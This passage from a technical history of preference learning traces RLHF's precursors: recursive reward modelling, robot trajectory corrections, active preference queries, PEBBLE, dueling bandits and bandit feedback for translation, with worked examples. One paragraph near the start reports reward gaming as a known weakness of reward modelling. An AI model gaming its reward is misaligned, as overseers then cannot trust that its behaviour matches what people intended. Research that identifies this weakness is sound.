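Both results reappear in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, in which Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper, and five co-authors turned the method into a general research programme. They defined the agent alignment problem as how to create agents that behave as the user intends. They proposed learning what the user wants with a reward model and learning how to achieve it with RL. Engineers can then replace the agent with a better one without collecting all the feedback again.

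The proposal assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike's team admitted that the second assumption fails for some tasks. Judging a yes-or-no answer, for example, can be as hard as giving it, although asking for an explanation as well may make the judging easier. They thought reward gaming, of the kind that the frozen model allowed, was possibly the approach's greatest weakness. They set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should follow.

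They list preferences between trajectories as one of several ways to communicate a goal, and cite university work by Fürnkranz and Akrour as well as the PbRL survey. For learning from preferences with deep networks, they cite both the 2017 paper and the Heidelberg work on translation.

Leike's team planned for tasks far beyond games, and imagined an agent that writes a fantasy novel. A person could judge the novel only by reading the whole book, so other agents would help by summarising the plot, checking the spelling and assessing the characters. The team would train these helpers with reward models too. They called this recursive reward modelling, and it resembles the bootstrapping plan that Christiano had presented in January 2017. They did not know whether small mistakes by the helpers would grow from one round to the next or whether the training could correct them.

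## Preference learning in university robotics

While the labs were collecting thousands of comparisons, robotics researchers at Cornell, Berkeley and Stanford were looking for ways to learn preferences from a few dozen. They had in mind household robots, checkout robots and self-driving cars, which have to suit the person who uses them. Contractors can't answer on that person's behalf, and few owners would compare 5,000 pairs of clips before using their robot.

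### Correcting a robot's path

An ordinary path planner finds a way for a robot arm to move an object without hitting anything, but it does not account for preferences such as keeping a knife well away from the customer or moving a heavy item around the eggs rather than over them. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) taught a Baxter robot such preferences for a grocery checkout by having users improve its paths a little at a time.

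The Cornell algorithm scores a path with a weighted sum of features. Seventy-five of them describe the movement, including the position of the elbow, the tilt of the object and how jerkily it travels. Others describe what happens when two kinds of object come close, such as something sharp and something fragile. The algorithm learns the weights in a loop:

1. The planner samples a set of paths for the task and ranks them by their current scores.
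2. The user accepts the top path or supplies a slightly better one. On a screen, this means clicking the first path in the list that beats the top one. On the robot, the user pushes the arm by hand and moves a single point of the path, while the motors cancel out the arm's weight.
3. The algorithm adds the features of the improved path to the weights and subtracts those of the rejected path.

If the robot proposes to carry a knife past a vase of flowers at a distance of 0.1 metres and the user moves the path out to 0.4 metres, the weight on that distance rises by 0.3.

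The user never has to show the robot the best path. The four researchers, including Thorsten Joachims, who also worked on search rankings, compare the task to web search, where clicking on a better result is much easier than naming the best page for a query. They proved that the robot's average shortfall from the best path has an upper limit proportional to 1/(α√T), where T is the number of corrections and α is the share of the possible improvement that a typical correction achieves. A user whose corrections achieve a tenth of the possible improvement will still teach the robot, but needs 25 times as many corrections to reach the same limit as a user whose corrections achieve half.

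To measure quality, the researchers had an expert rate 1,300 paths for 16 checkout tasks and hid the ratings from the algorithm. On a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, the algorithm's top choices averaged 0.89 over 20 rounds of feedback. A planner with hand-coded preferences got 0.57, and one that considered only geometry got 0.40. Another learning method got 0.45 because it treated every correction as the ideal path, not as a relative judgment, and the corrections contradicted one another.

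Five people from outside the project then trained the robot on ten tasks. On average, they were satisfied with a task after three re-rankings, two corrections by hand and 5.5 minutes. They also scored one another's results, and two of the five preferred the others' paths to their own, so the study gives little evidence that the robot had learned anyone's personal taste. The robot also needed few corrections largely because the researchers designed its features by hand and assumed that it already knew which objects were fragile or sharp. In a fuller version of the study, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), Jain, Sharma and colleagues ran the method on a second robot, the PR2, and offered three ways of giving corrections.

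### Questions that halve the uncertainty

In July 2017, a month after OpenAI announced its work with DeepMind, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues presented a method from Berkeley that asks people to compare two trajectories of a simulated car (*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*). They argued that people find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive driving manoeuvre or give it a numerical reward. Other research had found that people's demonstrations tend to differ from their stated preferences.

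The reward is again a weighted sum of features. In the driving simulator, the features are how well the car keeps to its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other vehicles. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights rather than a single best guess. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order of preference unchanged, so the algorithm considers only weight vectors of length at most 1. For two trajectories A and B, A's reward minus B's is w·ψ, where w is the weight vector and ψ is the features of A minus the features of B. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this difference into the probability that the person prefers A.

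Take only two features, speed and distance from other cars, and three candidate lists of weights with equal probability. In clip A the car is 2 units faster, and in clip B it keeps 2 units more distance, so ψ = (2, −2). The person picks A. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each candidate by the chance that this candidate gave to the answer:

| Weights (speed, distance) | Probability before | Chance of picking A | Product | Probability after |
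|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The products add up to 0.5, so the answer has removed half of the probability. Dividing each product by 0.5 makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The average weights move from (0.53, 0.53) to (0.71, 0.36), towards those of a driver who likes speed.

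Picking B would also have removed half. Now suppose one car is 2 units faster and keeps 2 units more distance. All three candidates give it a high chance of being picked (0.88, 0.92 and 0.88), so that answer would remove only 11 percent. The algorithm scores each question by the answer that would remove less, and chooses the question with the highest score. Researchers call this criterion maximum volume removal.

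Christiano and colleagues picked their questions from clips that the agent had already produced, whereas Sadigh and colleagues computed theirs with an optimiser. The optimiser adjusts the starting situation, the other car's actions and the two sequences of actions by the person's car to find a question that removes as much volume as it can. Both clips have the same start and the same traffic, which avoids the problem with different starting states that Wirth and colleagues raised. But this method requires a model of how the car moves.

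Sadigh's team also proved that, with three times as many questions as the best possible strategy, the method removes at least 95 percent as much volume, a result restated in Bıyık and Sadigh's *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018). In the driving experiments, the estimated reward approached the true one faster than when questions were not actively chosen or not computed. The team then ran a user study in which the driving preferences learned from different people were similar. This is reassuring about the method, but a task on which most drivers agree is a weak test of whether a robot can adapt to one person.

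### Waiting for the next question

When Bıyık and Sadigh timed the optimiser on the driving task, it took 79.2 seconds to prepare each question. At that speed, someone answering 150 questions would spend more than three hours waiting.

Bıyık, who worked with Sadigh at Stanford, prepared ten questions at a time. Asking for the ten that score best individually does not work well, because they tend to be nearly the same question. Their best remedy, successive elimination, has four steps:

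1. Generate 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance.
2. Keep the 200 whose answers are most uncertain under the current distribution.
3. Find the two most similar pairs among them and drop the one with the more predictable answer.
4. Repeat step 3 until ten are left.

This cut the preparation time to 5.5 seconds per question. However, the distribution stays the same until all ten answers are in, so later questions in a batch can't build on earlier answers. In a simple test system, the one-at-a-time method needed the fewest questions. But on two other tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing an object into a basket, it did worse than the batches, probably because its optimiser got stuck on poor questions.

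Ten people then answered 150 questions each on the driving and tossing tasks. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving in a scenario where the speed was fixed, and about 100 for tossing. The driving answers again mostly agreed, but one person preferred colliding to leaving the road, and another thought some collisions were near misses and acceptable for the sake of speed. The learned weights for these two people were also less certain.

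The group kept working on how to choose batches. Biyik and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, use determinantal point processes, probability models that favour sets of dissimilar items.

### Questions a person can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a problem with volume removal using a household robot that is learning how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. Splitting the range in half gives the question "4.9 or 5.1 metres per second?" The answer would rule out half the possibilities, but nobody can see the difference between the two speeds.

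They also proved that a question teaching the robot nothing is among the best by the volume removal criterion. If the two clips are identical, every candidate gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer removes half the distribution, and no question can do better than that. They argue that volume removal had worked in practice only because the optimiser usually stopped at some other question before finding this one.

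Their replacement is information gain, measured in bits:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each candidate's prediction)

H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of a yes-or-no answer. It is 1 bit for a coin flip and 0 for a certain answer. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the person's answer. The formula subtracts the second term, which is high when the person would find the choice hard.

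In the example with three candidates, take three questions and compare the two criteria:

| Difference between the clips, ψ | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), identical clips | half | 0 bits |
| (2, −2) | half | 0.23 bits |
| (6, −6) | half | 0.62 bits |

Volume removal rates all three pairs the same. Information gain favours the pair with the biggest trade-off, because a driver who likes speed and one who likes distance would both answer it almost without hesitation.

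The researchers added a rule for when to stop asking questions. They give each question a penalty for burdens such as the time it takes to answer, and the robot stops when no remaining question is worth more than its penalty. With a penalty of 0.3 bits, the robot in the example would ask the (6, −6) question but not the (2, −2) one.

The user studies were small, with 15 people working with simulations of driving and tossing and 12 with a real Fetch robot. Each answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. On driving and tossing, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions, by a statistically significant margin. The researchers say the method's main limitation is that it depends on a formula for how people choose. If the formula is wrong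 about what a person can tell apart, the robot will still ask questions that are too hard.

Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2017 driving paper and of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to learn more from each answer. She and two researchers at the University of California, Merced, argued that comparisons are easy for people but not very informative, so the robot should also ask about features. Their proposal is summarised in a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a safety research group at Berkeley (*Anca Dragan Publishes “Learning from Richer Human Guidance”*, 2018). Both Stanford papers, on batches and on easy questions, acknowledge a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. So an interest in AI safety supported this work as well as the labs' work.

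More recently, the questions have been asked during the drive. In an example from *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023), the car has not learned how aggressive its driver is, so it asks whether to slow down or overtake by turning right. On driving tasks, the method needed fewer questions on average than two alternatives and scored significantly better.

### Starting from demonstrations

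A comparison gives at most one bit of information, so it takes many to pin down a reward from scratch. A demonstration gives much more, but demonstrations on a robot with many joints are often clumsy. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues used demonstrations to get a rough starting distribution over the reward weights, then refined it with comparisons. This was considerably more efficient than comparisons alone, and users preferred it to inverse RL. Ibarz and colleagues had combined demonstrations and comparisons for Atari games a year earlier.

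T-REX, which Daniel Brown and colleagues developed at the University of Texas at Austin in 2019, needs no new questions during training. It takes mediocre demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best, and trains a neural network to give higher scores to the better ones. An agent trained on that score often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration. The idea is that the network learns from the ranking what makes one demonstration better than another, and can extrapolate beyond the best one. T-REX uses a deep network and RL, so it is closer to the labs' method than the Stanford work is.

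### PEBBLE and the return to deep networks

In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh wrote that the deep approach can increase the number of questions needed. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, tried to reduce that number while still using a neural network. They kept the 2017 reward model, with the Bradley–Terry formula and comparisons of short clips, and made two changes to the training around it.

PEBBLE lets the agent explore before asking a person to compare clips of its behaviour. A policy acts at random at the start of training, so comparing two clips of it reveals little about the goal. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent is instead rewarded for reaching situations unlike those it has seen before. The reward for each situation is the logarithm of the distance to one of its nearest neighbours in the agent's stored experience. The first clips a person sees then show a variety of coherent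 movements.

Lee and colleagues also changed the RL algorithm. The algorithms used in 2017 worked well with a changing reward but wasted data because they learned only from fresh experience. An off-policy algorithm reuses stored experience, but the stored rewards come from older versions of the reward model, so PEBBLE recalculates them all whenever the reward model changes. On a four-legged walking task, this relabelling improved performance a great deal, and the exploration improved it further.

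Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with their own version of the 2017 method, which used the newer RL algorithm PPO. A program answered all the questions using the true reward. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 answers did as well as its RL algorithm did with the true reward. The 2017 method did worse than PPO did with the true reward, even with 2,100 answers. PEBBLE also did better than the 2017 method on all six tasks with a robot arm, such as opening a door. Each result is an average of ten runs, which makes it more reliable than the 2017 results with human feedback, which came from single runs. Some of PEBBLE's gain came from exploration, which also helped the older method on two of the three walking and running tasks.

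With the researchers as judges, PEBBLE taught the Hopper robot a backflip in 50 comparisons, a trick that had taken about 900 in 2017. It taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg in 200. Walker, a robot that had learned to walk on one leg from its hand-written reward, learned to walk on both after 200 comparisons. These results are video demonstrations by people who knew the system well, so the 18-to-1 reduction in comparisons overstates what an ordinary user should expect.

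PEBBLE mostly chose pairs of clips for which the reward model's prediction was closest to an even chance. This helped on the four-legged robot but made no difference on two simpler tasks. Such pairs can also be nearly identical, a problem Bıyık's group had already found with volume removal. PEBBLE's main experiments could not reveal this problem because the simulated teacher compared true rewards and could always tell two clips apart. Later in 2021, Lee, Smith and Abbeel, this time with Dragan, addressed the general weakness of such tests with B-Pref, a benchmark that evaluates algorithms on simulated teachers who make mistakes, skip some pairs or give most weight to the end of a clip.

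### Scores without reinforcement learning

The number of answers depended heavily on what the algorithm had to learn:

| Work | Form of the score | Answers | Who gave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 2013 | Weights on hand-made features | About 5 corrections per task | 5 users |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Neural networks | 700 per simulated robot task | Contractors |
| Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018 | 4 weights | About 70 for driving, 100 for tossing | 10 users |
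| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Neural networks | 1,400 | A program |
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Neural networks | 50 to 200 | The researchers |

Learning four weights takes few human answers because the researchers have already chosen the features that might matter. In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh left learning the features from trajectories to future work, though the 2017 lab method could already do this. Hand-made features would not work for language, because nobody can list the features of a good answer.

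People corrected a real robot at Cornell four years before the 2017 lab paper, while most of the European experiments used a program as the judge. This supports the account that traces RLHF to universities, but less than it seems to, because neither the Cornell work nor the Stanford batch study trained a policy by RL. Cornell's planner sampled paths and took the one with the highest score, and Bıyık and Sadigh optimised the car's steering directly against the learned weights. The two studies are precedents for the reward model and for choosing good questions to ask people, but not for the whole RLHF process.

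The Berkeley driving paper is the closest precedent in date to the lab paper, but its published version appeared too late for the lab paper to use. Christiano had been at Berkeley the year before, so the two teams may have known of each other's plans, but the dates can't show whether they did. The driving paper says it builds on label ranking, the main technique in the German work of 2011 and 2012, while the Cornell algorithm adapts one developed for search engines. These different sources fit the view that several fields were arriving at the same idea.

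By 2021 universities were also borrowing from the labs. PEBBLE cites Akrour's, Wilson's and Wirth's papers as well as Sadigh's, but it takes its reward model from Christiano and colleagues and uses their method as its main baseline. Its results are also evidence against their view that asking fewer questions would bring little further benefit.

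## Learning from clicks and dueling bandits: ancestor or separate line?

Thorsten Joachims, one of the researchers behind Cornell's checkout robot, had by then spent more than a decade studying how to learn from the comparisons people make, without noticing, when they click on search results. Two products of this research look a lot like parts of RLHF. One is the ranking SVM, which Akrour's group used to score robot behaviour. The other is the dueling bandit, a mathematical problem in which an algorithm must find the best of several options from comparisons alone.

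### Turning clicks into comparisons

A search engine could improve its rankings if people rated the pages it found, but they rarely agree to do that. Joachims's 2002 paper *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* proposed using clicks instead, which are easy to record. But clicks are an unreliable measure of quality, because people look at the first few results and click on whatever seems most promising there, even if a much better page is further down. Joachims cites an earlier test of three ranking methods on a search engine at Carnegie Mellon University. People judged the methods to differ substantially in quality, but the average position of the clicked links was about the same for all three, between 6.04 and 6.26.

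Joachims therefore treated clicks as comparisons. Suppose someone searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7. They had to pass link 2 to reach link 3, so they probably thought link 3 was more relevant. For the same reason, they probably preferred link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6. These clicks give five preferences, but none involves link 1, and they don't show whether any of the links was good.

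Under this rule, the preferred link in every pair stood lower on the page, so an algorithm could satisfy all the pairs from a search by reversing the old ranking. To counter this, Joachims added 50 artificial pairs for every clicked page, in which that page was preferred to a randomly chosen candidate. These pairs stabilised the learning and kept the new ranking fairly close to the old one. The KL penalty in InstructGPT has a similar purpose.

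Joachims trained the ranking SVM on these pairs, describing each page by about 20,000 features, such as its rank in other search engines and the overlap between its title and the query. Finding the weights that order the most pairs correctly is intractable in general, so the ranking SVM instead minimises the total amount by which pairs fall short of the margin. He also showed that this is equivalent to ordinary classification on the differences between two pages' features.

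Joachims tried the method on Striver, a search engine he had built on top of Google and four others. About 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it as they would any search engine. After 260 queries with clicks, he trained a ranking on them and compared it with Google's on 88 new queries. People clicked more on the learned ranking's top results in 29 queries and more on Google's in 13. The rest were ties or had no clicks. The difference was statistically significant, but the users were a small group with similar interests, and the learned weights favoured a site for scientific papers.

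### Letting clicks choose between two rankings

To compare Striver with Google, Joachims used a technique now known as interleaving. It merges two rankings, A and B, into one list, so that however far down the list a reader goes, they have seen almost the same number of top results from each. The reader can't tell which ranking a link came from. In one of his examples, a person clicked three links, all in A's top four but only one in B's, so the search counts in favour of A.

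In 2008, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims compared the reliability of interleaving with that of absolute measures of user behaviour, the kind an ordinary A/B test collects by showing each ranking to a different half of the users. According to their findings, quoted in the blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), none of the absolute measures gave reliable results with the amount of data they had, while both versions of interleaving gave consistent and mostly significant results. They related this to taste tests, in which people find it hard to put a number on a flavour but can say which of two they prefer.

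There was also evidence that the comparisons matched what people thought. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005, reprinted 2017) tracked searchers' eyes and checked their clicks against relevance judgments made by hand. Clicks were biased as absolute judgments, but the preferences derived from them were reasonably accurate on average. This is better evidence for using comparisons than Christiano and colleagues offered in 2017, although choosing a link differs from judging two video clips.

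### Finding the best option from duels alone

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and sees its reward. It has to try all the arms to find the best one without using too many turns on the others. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) replaced the reward with a duel, in which the algorithm picks two of K arms and learns only which one won. Its example is a company that installs a search engine with K ranking methods and wants to find the best one for its own documents, using clicks on interleaved results.

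For two arms b and b′, they write

P(b beats b′) = 1/2 + ε(b, b′)

where ε measures how easy it is to tell the arms apart. If b wins 60 percent of the time, ε is 0.1. The algorithm never sees a payment, so Yue and colleagues define its regret by comparing the arms it shows with the best arm, b*. Strong regret adds ε(b*, b) for both arms in every duel, and weak regret counts only the better of the two. Take three ranking methods, where A beats B 60 percent of the time and A beats C 70 percent of the time:

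| Methods compared | Strong regret | Weak regret |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0 |
| A and A | 0 | 0 |

Once the algorithm is sure of A, it can pit A against itself for ever at no cost.

Their first algorithm, Interleaved Filter 1, works by elimination:

1. Pick one arm at random as the champion.
2. Compare the champion with each remaining arm in turn, over and over, and record the champion's share of wins against each.
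3. Put a margin of √(ln(TK²)/t) on either side of each share, where t is the number of duels between the two arms so far and T is the total number of duels planned.
4. Remove an arm once the champion's share against it is above one half by more than the margin.
5. If the champion's share against some arm falls below one half by more than the margin, remove the champion, make that arm the new champion and start the records again.
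6. Stop when one arm is left, and use it for the remaining duels.

With three methods and 10,000 duels, ln(TK²) is 11.4. Suppose A is the first champion and wins exactly as often as expected. It needs about 285 duels against C to eliminate it, when the margin shrinks to 0.2, and about 1,140 against B to eliminate it. The strong regret is 285 × 0.2 = 57 for C and 1,140 × 0.1 = 114 for B. B adds more regret in total, even though each duel against it adds less, because eliminating it takes four times as many duels.

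Whenever a champion is beaten, a second version also removes every arm that was behind it, even if the evidence was not yet conclusive. This version's expected regret is at most proportional to (K/ε) ln T, where ε is the gap between the two best arms. Yue and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

These guarantees assume that the arms have a true order from best to worst and that the gaps between them are consistent. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 61 percent of the time, A has to beat C between 61 and 71 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions and predicts 70 percent. It is one of two examples that Yue and colleagues give. The other is based on the normal curve, much like the model Wilson's group used for clips. In *Beat the Mean Bandit*, Yue and Joachims later relaxed the condition on the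 gaps.

### A step in a random direction

A company can compare a handful of ranking methods directly, but a method with hundreds of adjustable weights has too many versions to compare them all. Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, addressed this problem with dueling bandit gradient descent. The algorithm keeps a current set of weights. For each query, it tries a small change in a random direction and interleaves the results from the current and changed weights. If the changed weights win, the algorithm moves the current weights a little in that direction, and otherwise it keeps them as they are.

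A single duel gives little information, but better directions win more often, so on average the steps improve the weights. The proof assumes that every set of weights has a hidden value and that the difference between two values determines the chance of winning. With the usual logistic curve, this is again the Bradley–Terry model. But the algorithm never estimates the hidden value, whereas most of the effort in RLHF goes into estimating it. Total regret over T queries grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), so halving the guaranteed average regret can take 16 times as many queries.

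In simulations with 50 weights, the algorithm did about as well as an older method that received the exact probability of winning each duel. Yue and Joachims also ran it on Microsoft search data with 367 features for each query-page pair. A program simulated the users, choosing each winner at random but favouring the ranking with more relevant results at the top.

### When there is no best option

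Preferences can run in a circle even when everyone is consistent. Suppose ten people rank three answers to a question:

- four people put A first, then B, then C;
- two people put B first, then C, then A;
- four people put C first, then A, then B.

Eight of the ten prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. The champion in Interleaved Filter could therefore lose to a challenger that an earlier champion would have beaten. Researchers have proposed several definitions of the winner for such cases.

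A Condorcet winner beats every other option more than half the time. Here there isn't one, because each answer loses to one of the others.

The Borda winner has the highest average chance of beating the other options. A's average is (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6, C's is 0.5 and B's is 0.4, so A wins, even though most people prefer C to A. A Borda winner always exists, apart from ties, but which option wins depends on what else is on the list. For example, C would overtake A if the list had four nearly identical versions of C.

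The von Neumann winner is a lottery over the options that no single option beats more than half the time. In the example, it chooses A with probability 0.2, B with 0.2 and C with 0.6. Against A, the lottery wins 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.5 of the time, and it also ties with B and C. Von Neumann's work on two-player games implies that such a lottery always exists. The lottery is less attractive to someone who receives answer B, since eight people in ten prefer A to B.

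The regret guarantees depend partly on how the winner is defined. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha et al., 2020) allows arbitrary preferences, even ones chosen by an opponent, and measures regret against the Borda winner. In that setting, the best achievable regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3), much faster than the logarithmic growth that Yue and colleagues obtained by assuming a fixed order.

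Training a reward model makes this choice implicitly. If the model learns from equally many comparisons of each pair in the example, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a score of 0.27, C 0 and B −0.27. It predicts that 57 percent of people prefer A to C, but 60 percent prefer C. A language model that only maximised this score would always give answer A, the Borda winner.

### Whole policies as arms

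The early European work on PbRL took the ranking SVM and the bandit idea from this field. The ranking SVM spread well beyond Akrour's group. Wirth and colleagues list four research groups, including their own at Darmstadt, that used its loss between 2010 and 2015. Róbert Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and others brought in the bandit idea by treating each complete policy as an arm.

The algorithm in their 2013 and 2014 papers keeps a set of candidate policies. It picks two, runs both from the same starting state and compares the two trajectories. If the trajectories can't be ranked, each policy gets half a win. The algorithm drops a candidate once a statistical bound shows that it is unlikely to be among the best, which is also how Interleaved Filter drops an arm. An evolution strategy then produces new candidates from the survivors, and the comparisons start again. At the end, the algorithm chooses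 the policy with the highest total chance of beating the others, which is a Borda winner among the candidates.

This is a real dueling bandit inside a reinforcement learning algorithm, but by the margins calculated above, it would need over 1,100 answers to separate two policies when one wins 60 percent of the time. That is more than Christiano and colleagues needed to train the whole backflip, and it compares only one pair of policies.

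Wirth and colleagues describe the dueling bandit as an interactive but non-sequential problem. Choosing one ranking does not affect which query comes next, whereas a robot's action determines its next situation. Reinforcement learning has to account for the effect of actions on later situations, which the bandit theory of 2009 does not address.

### Theory catches up with trajectories

From 2020, researchers extended dueling bandit theory to sequences of actions. That year, Novoseller and colleagues, including Yisong Yue, published dueling posterior sampling, an algorithm that keeps probabilities for how the environment works and what the user wants. It draws two guesses about both, works out the best policy for each guess, runs the two policies and asks the user which they prefer. The researchers proved that its average regret approaches zero over time.

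Also in 2020, Xu and colleagues combined dueling bandits with policy search and gave guarantees for a limited number of comparisons. They first showed that fixed preferences between trajectories may leave no unique best policy, which is the problem of the circle again. They avoided it by assuming that hidden rewards determine the chance of each answer. Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021) made a similar assumption in work they called dueling RL, and proved that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. These proofs apply to small sets of states or simple scoring functions. They show that learning from comparisons need not be much harder in principle than learning from rewards, but they don't cover a language model trained against a neural network.

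Other researchers allowed for circular preferences by giving up scores for individual answers. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts which answer people will prefer. Because its input includes both answers, it can represent the preferences in the example exactly. The method then searches for the von Neumann winner, a policy that no other policy beats on average. In practice, it also penalises moving away from the starting model, so the result is a compromise between that model and the von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text.

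How much this matters depends on how common circles are. Liu and colleagues (2025) proved that under their statistical model a circle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. Similarly, if a coin toss decided the majority preference between every two answers, the chance of a Condorcet winner would be 75 percent with three answers and about 2 percent with ten. But real readers agree far more than this assumes, since most of them prefer a correct answer to a wrong one. The theory shows that a single score can fail, but measuring how often it does requires data from readers.

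### How close the relationship is

Akrour's group adapted the ranking SVM from search, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues named that group's work as their closest precedent. RLHF therefore descends from research on clicks through the ranking SVM, but the 2017 method replaced the SVM's loss function with the Bradley–Terry formula. Yue and colleagues also used that formula, but they and the labs could each have taken it from statistics. The 2017 paper cites no work on dueling bandits.

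The two fields also had different goals. A search engine learns while people are using it, so every bad result it shows is a loss, and regret measures that loss. In the Atari experiments, low regret would have been the wrong goal because poor play early in training didn't matter. The experiments needed to save computing and the judges' time, and a clip of clumsy play was worth showing if the judge's answer improved the reward model.

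Dueling bandits are therefore more a cousin of RLHF than an ancestor, and most of their influence on it came after 2017. The connection may have been closer in university research on language. Wirth and colleagues note that by 2016, methods related to dueling bandits that learn by comparing two nearby points had been applied to structured prediction, the family of problems that includes translation. They cite Artem Sokolov, who belonged to the Heidelberg group that later trained translation systems on human judgments.

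## Human feedback in university translation, dialogue and summarisation research

Stefan Riezler's group at Heidelberg University began training translation systems on judgments of the systems' output in 2015, four years before OpenAI first applied its method to a language model. Dialogue and summarisation researchers ran similar experiments. How close each project came to RLHF depends on whether people or a program gave the feedback, whether the researchers trained a reward model on it, and how large the system was.

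### One translation, one judgment

A translation system normally learns from reference translations, which professionals are paid to write. Far more people can judge a translation than write one, and the users of an online service may do so for free. But these judgements, known as bandit feedback, contain much less information than a reference because they do not show where the mistakes are.

Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, which they had presented at a conference the year before, gave an algorithm for learning from such judgments. A structured prediction is an output made of many connected parts, such as a sentence. The system describes each possible translation y of a source sentence x by a list of features, φ(x, y), and its policy is a list of weights, w. The algorithm repeats these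 steps:

1. Give every candidate translation a probability proportional to exp(w·φ(x, y)).
2. Draw one translation at random according to these probabilities and show it to the user.
3. Receive a loss Δ(y) between 0, for a perfect translation, and 1.
4. Change the weights:

w_new = w − γ · Δ(y) · (φ(x, y) − φ̄)

Here γ is the learning rate and φ̄ is the probability-weighted average of the features over all candidates. The update moves the weights away from the features that set this translation apart from the average, and moves them further when the loss is higher.

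Suppose there are only two candidates, A with features (1, 0) and B with features (0, 1), and the weights are (0, 0), so each has a probability of 0.5. A has a loss of 0.8 and B a loss of 0.2. If the system draws A, then with a learning rate of 1 the weights become (−0.4, 0.4), and A's probability falls to 0.31. If it draws B, the weights become (0.1, −0.1), and B's probability falls to 0.45, although B is the better translation. This happens because the algorithm receives only the loss of the candidate it drew, so it has nothing to compare 0.2 with. But A's larger loss moves the weights further, so on average they change by (−0.15, 0.15), which favours B. This average is exactly a gradient descent step on the expected loss, and each single update is a noisy estimate of it. Sokolov and colleagues used this property to prove that the weights converge, though possibly only to a local optimum.

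They tested the algorithm on a French-to-English system trained on debates from the European Parliament, which had to adapt to news commentary. The system had 15 weights and chose among up to 5,000 ready-made translations of each sentence. A program, not users, scored each chosen translation with BLEU, a standard measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The learner never saw the reference. On a scale of 0 to 100, the system's BLEU score rose from 25.8 to 27.1. Tuning the same weights directly on reference translations of news gave 28.5. An adapted version of Yue and Joachims's dueling bandit algorithm reached 27.3, but it needs feedback on two translations of every sentence, which users may not be willing to give.

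Training went through 43,194 sentences up to 100 times, requiring as many as 4.3 million judgments. At ten seconds each, one person would need about six years of full-time work to make them. The experiment shows that one judgment per sentence is enough in principle, but it used far more judgments than would be practical to collect from people.

### The pairwise version

The Heidelberg group also worked out a version for comparisons, which Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*, analysed in detail. The system draws one translation, y1, with its current weights and another, y2, with the sign of every weight reversed. So y1 is usually a translation that the system rates highly and y2 one that it rates poorly. The user says which is better, and the weights change only if the user disagrees with the system's order:

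w_new = w − γ · Δ(y1, y2) · (d − d̄)

In this formula, d is φ(x, y1) − φ(x, y2), d̄ is its average over all possible pairs, and Δ is 1 if y1 is worse than y2 and 0 otherwise. In another version, Δ is how much worse y1 is. If the weights in the example are (0.5, −0.5), the system gives A a probability of 0.73. It will probably propose A over B, and when the user prefers B, A's probability drops to 0.48.

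The algorithm learns from preferences without a reward model, using each answer to update the policy directly and then discarding it. Sokolov and colleagues describe the set-up as RL with a single state, where choosing a whole translation is the only action.

They compared this algorithm with the one for single judgments and with one based on cross-entropy, which standard theory predicts should converge faster. The pairwise algorithm was the fastest on both of their tasks, translation and marking the noun phrases in a sentence, because its updates varied least. The cross-entropy algorithm divides each update by the probability of the output it drew, so a rare output can cause a very large update, which the researchers had to limit. Comparisons are usually recommended because people find them easier. These experiments suggested that they can also speed up learning, although a program again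 did the comparing.

### Neural networks and imperfect judges

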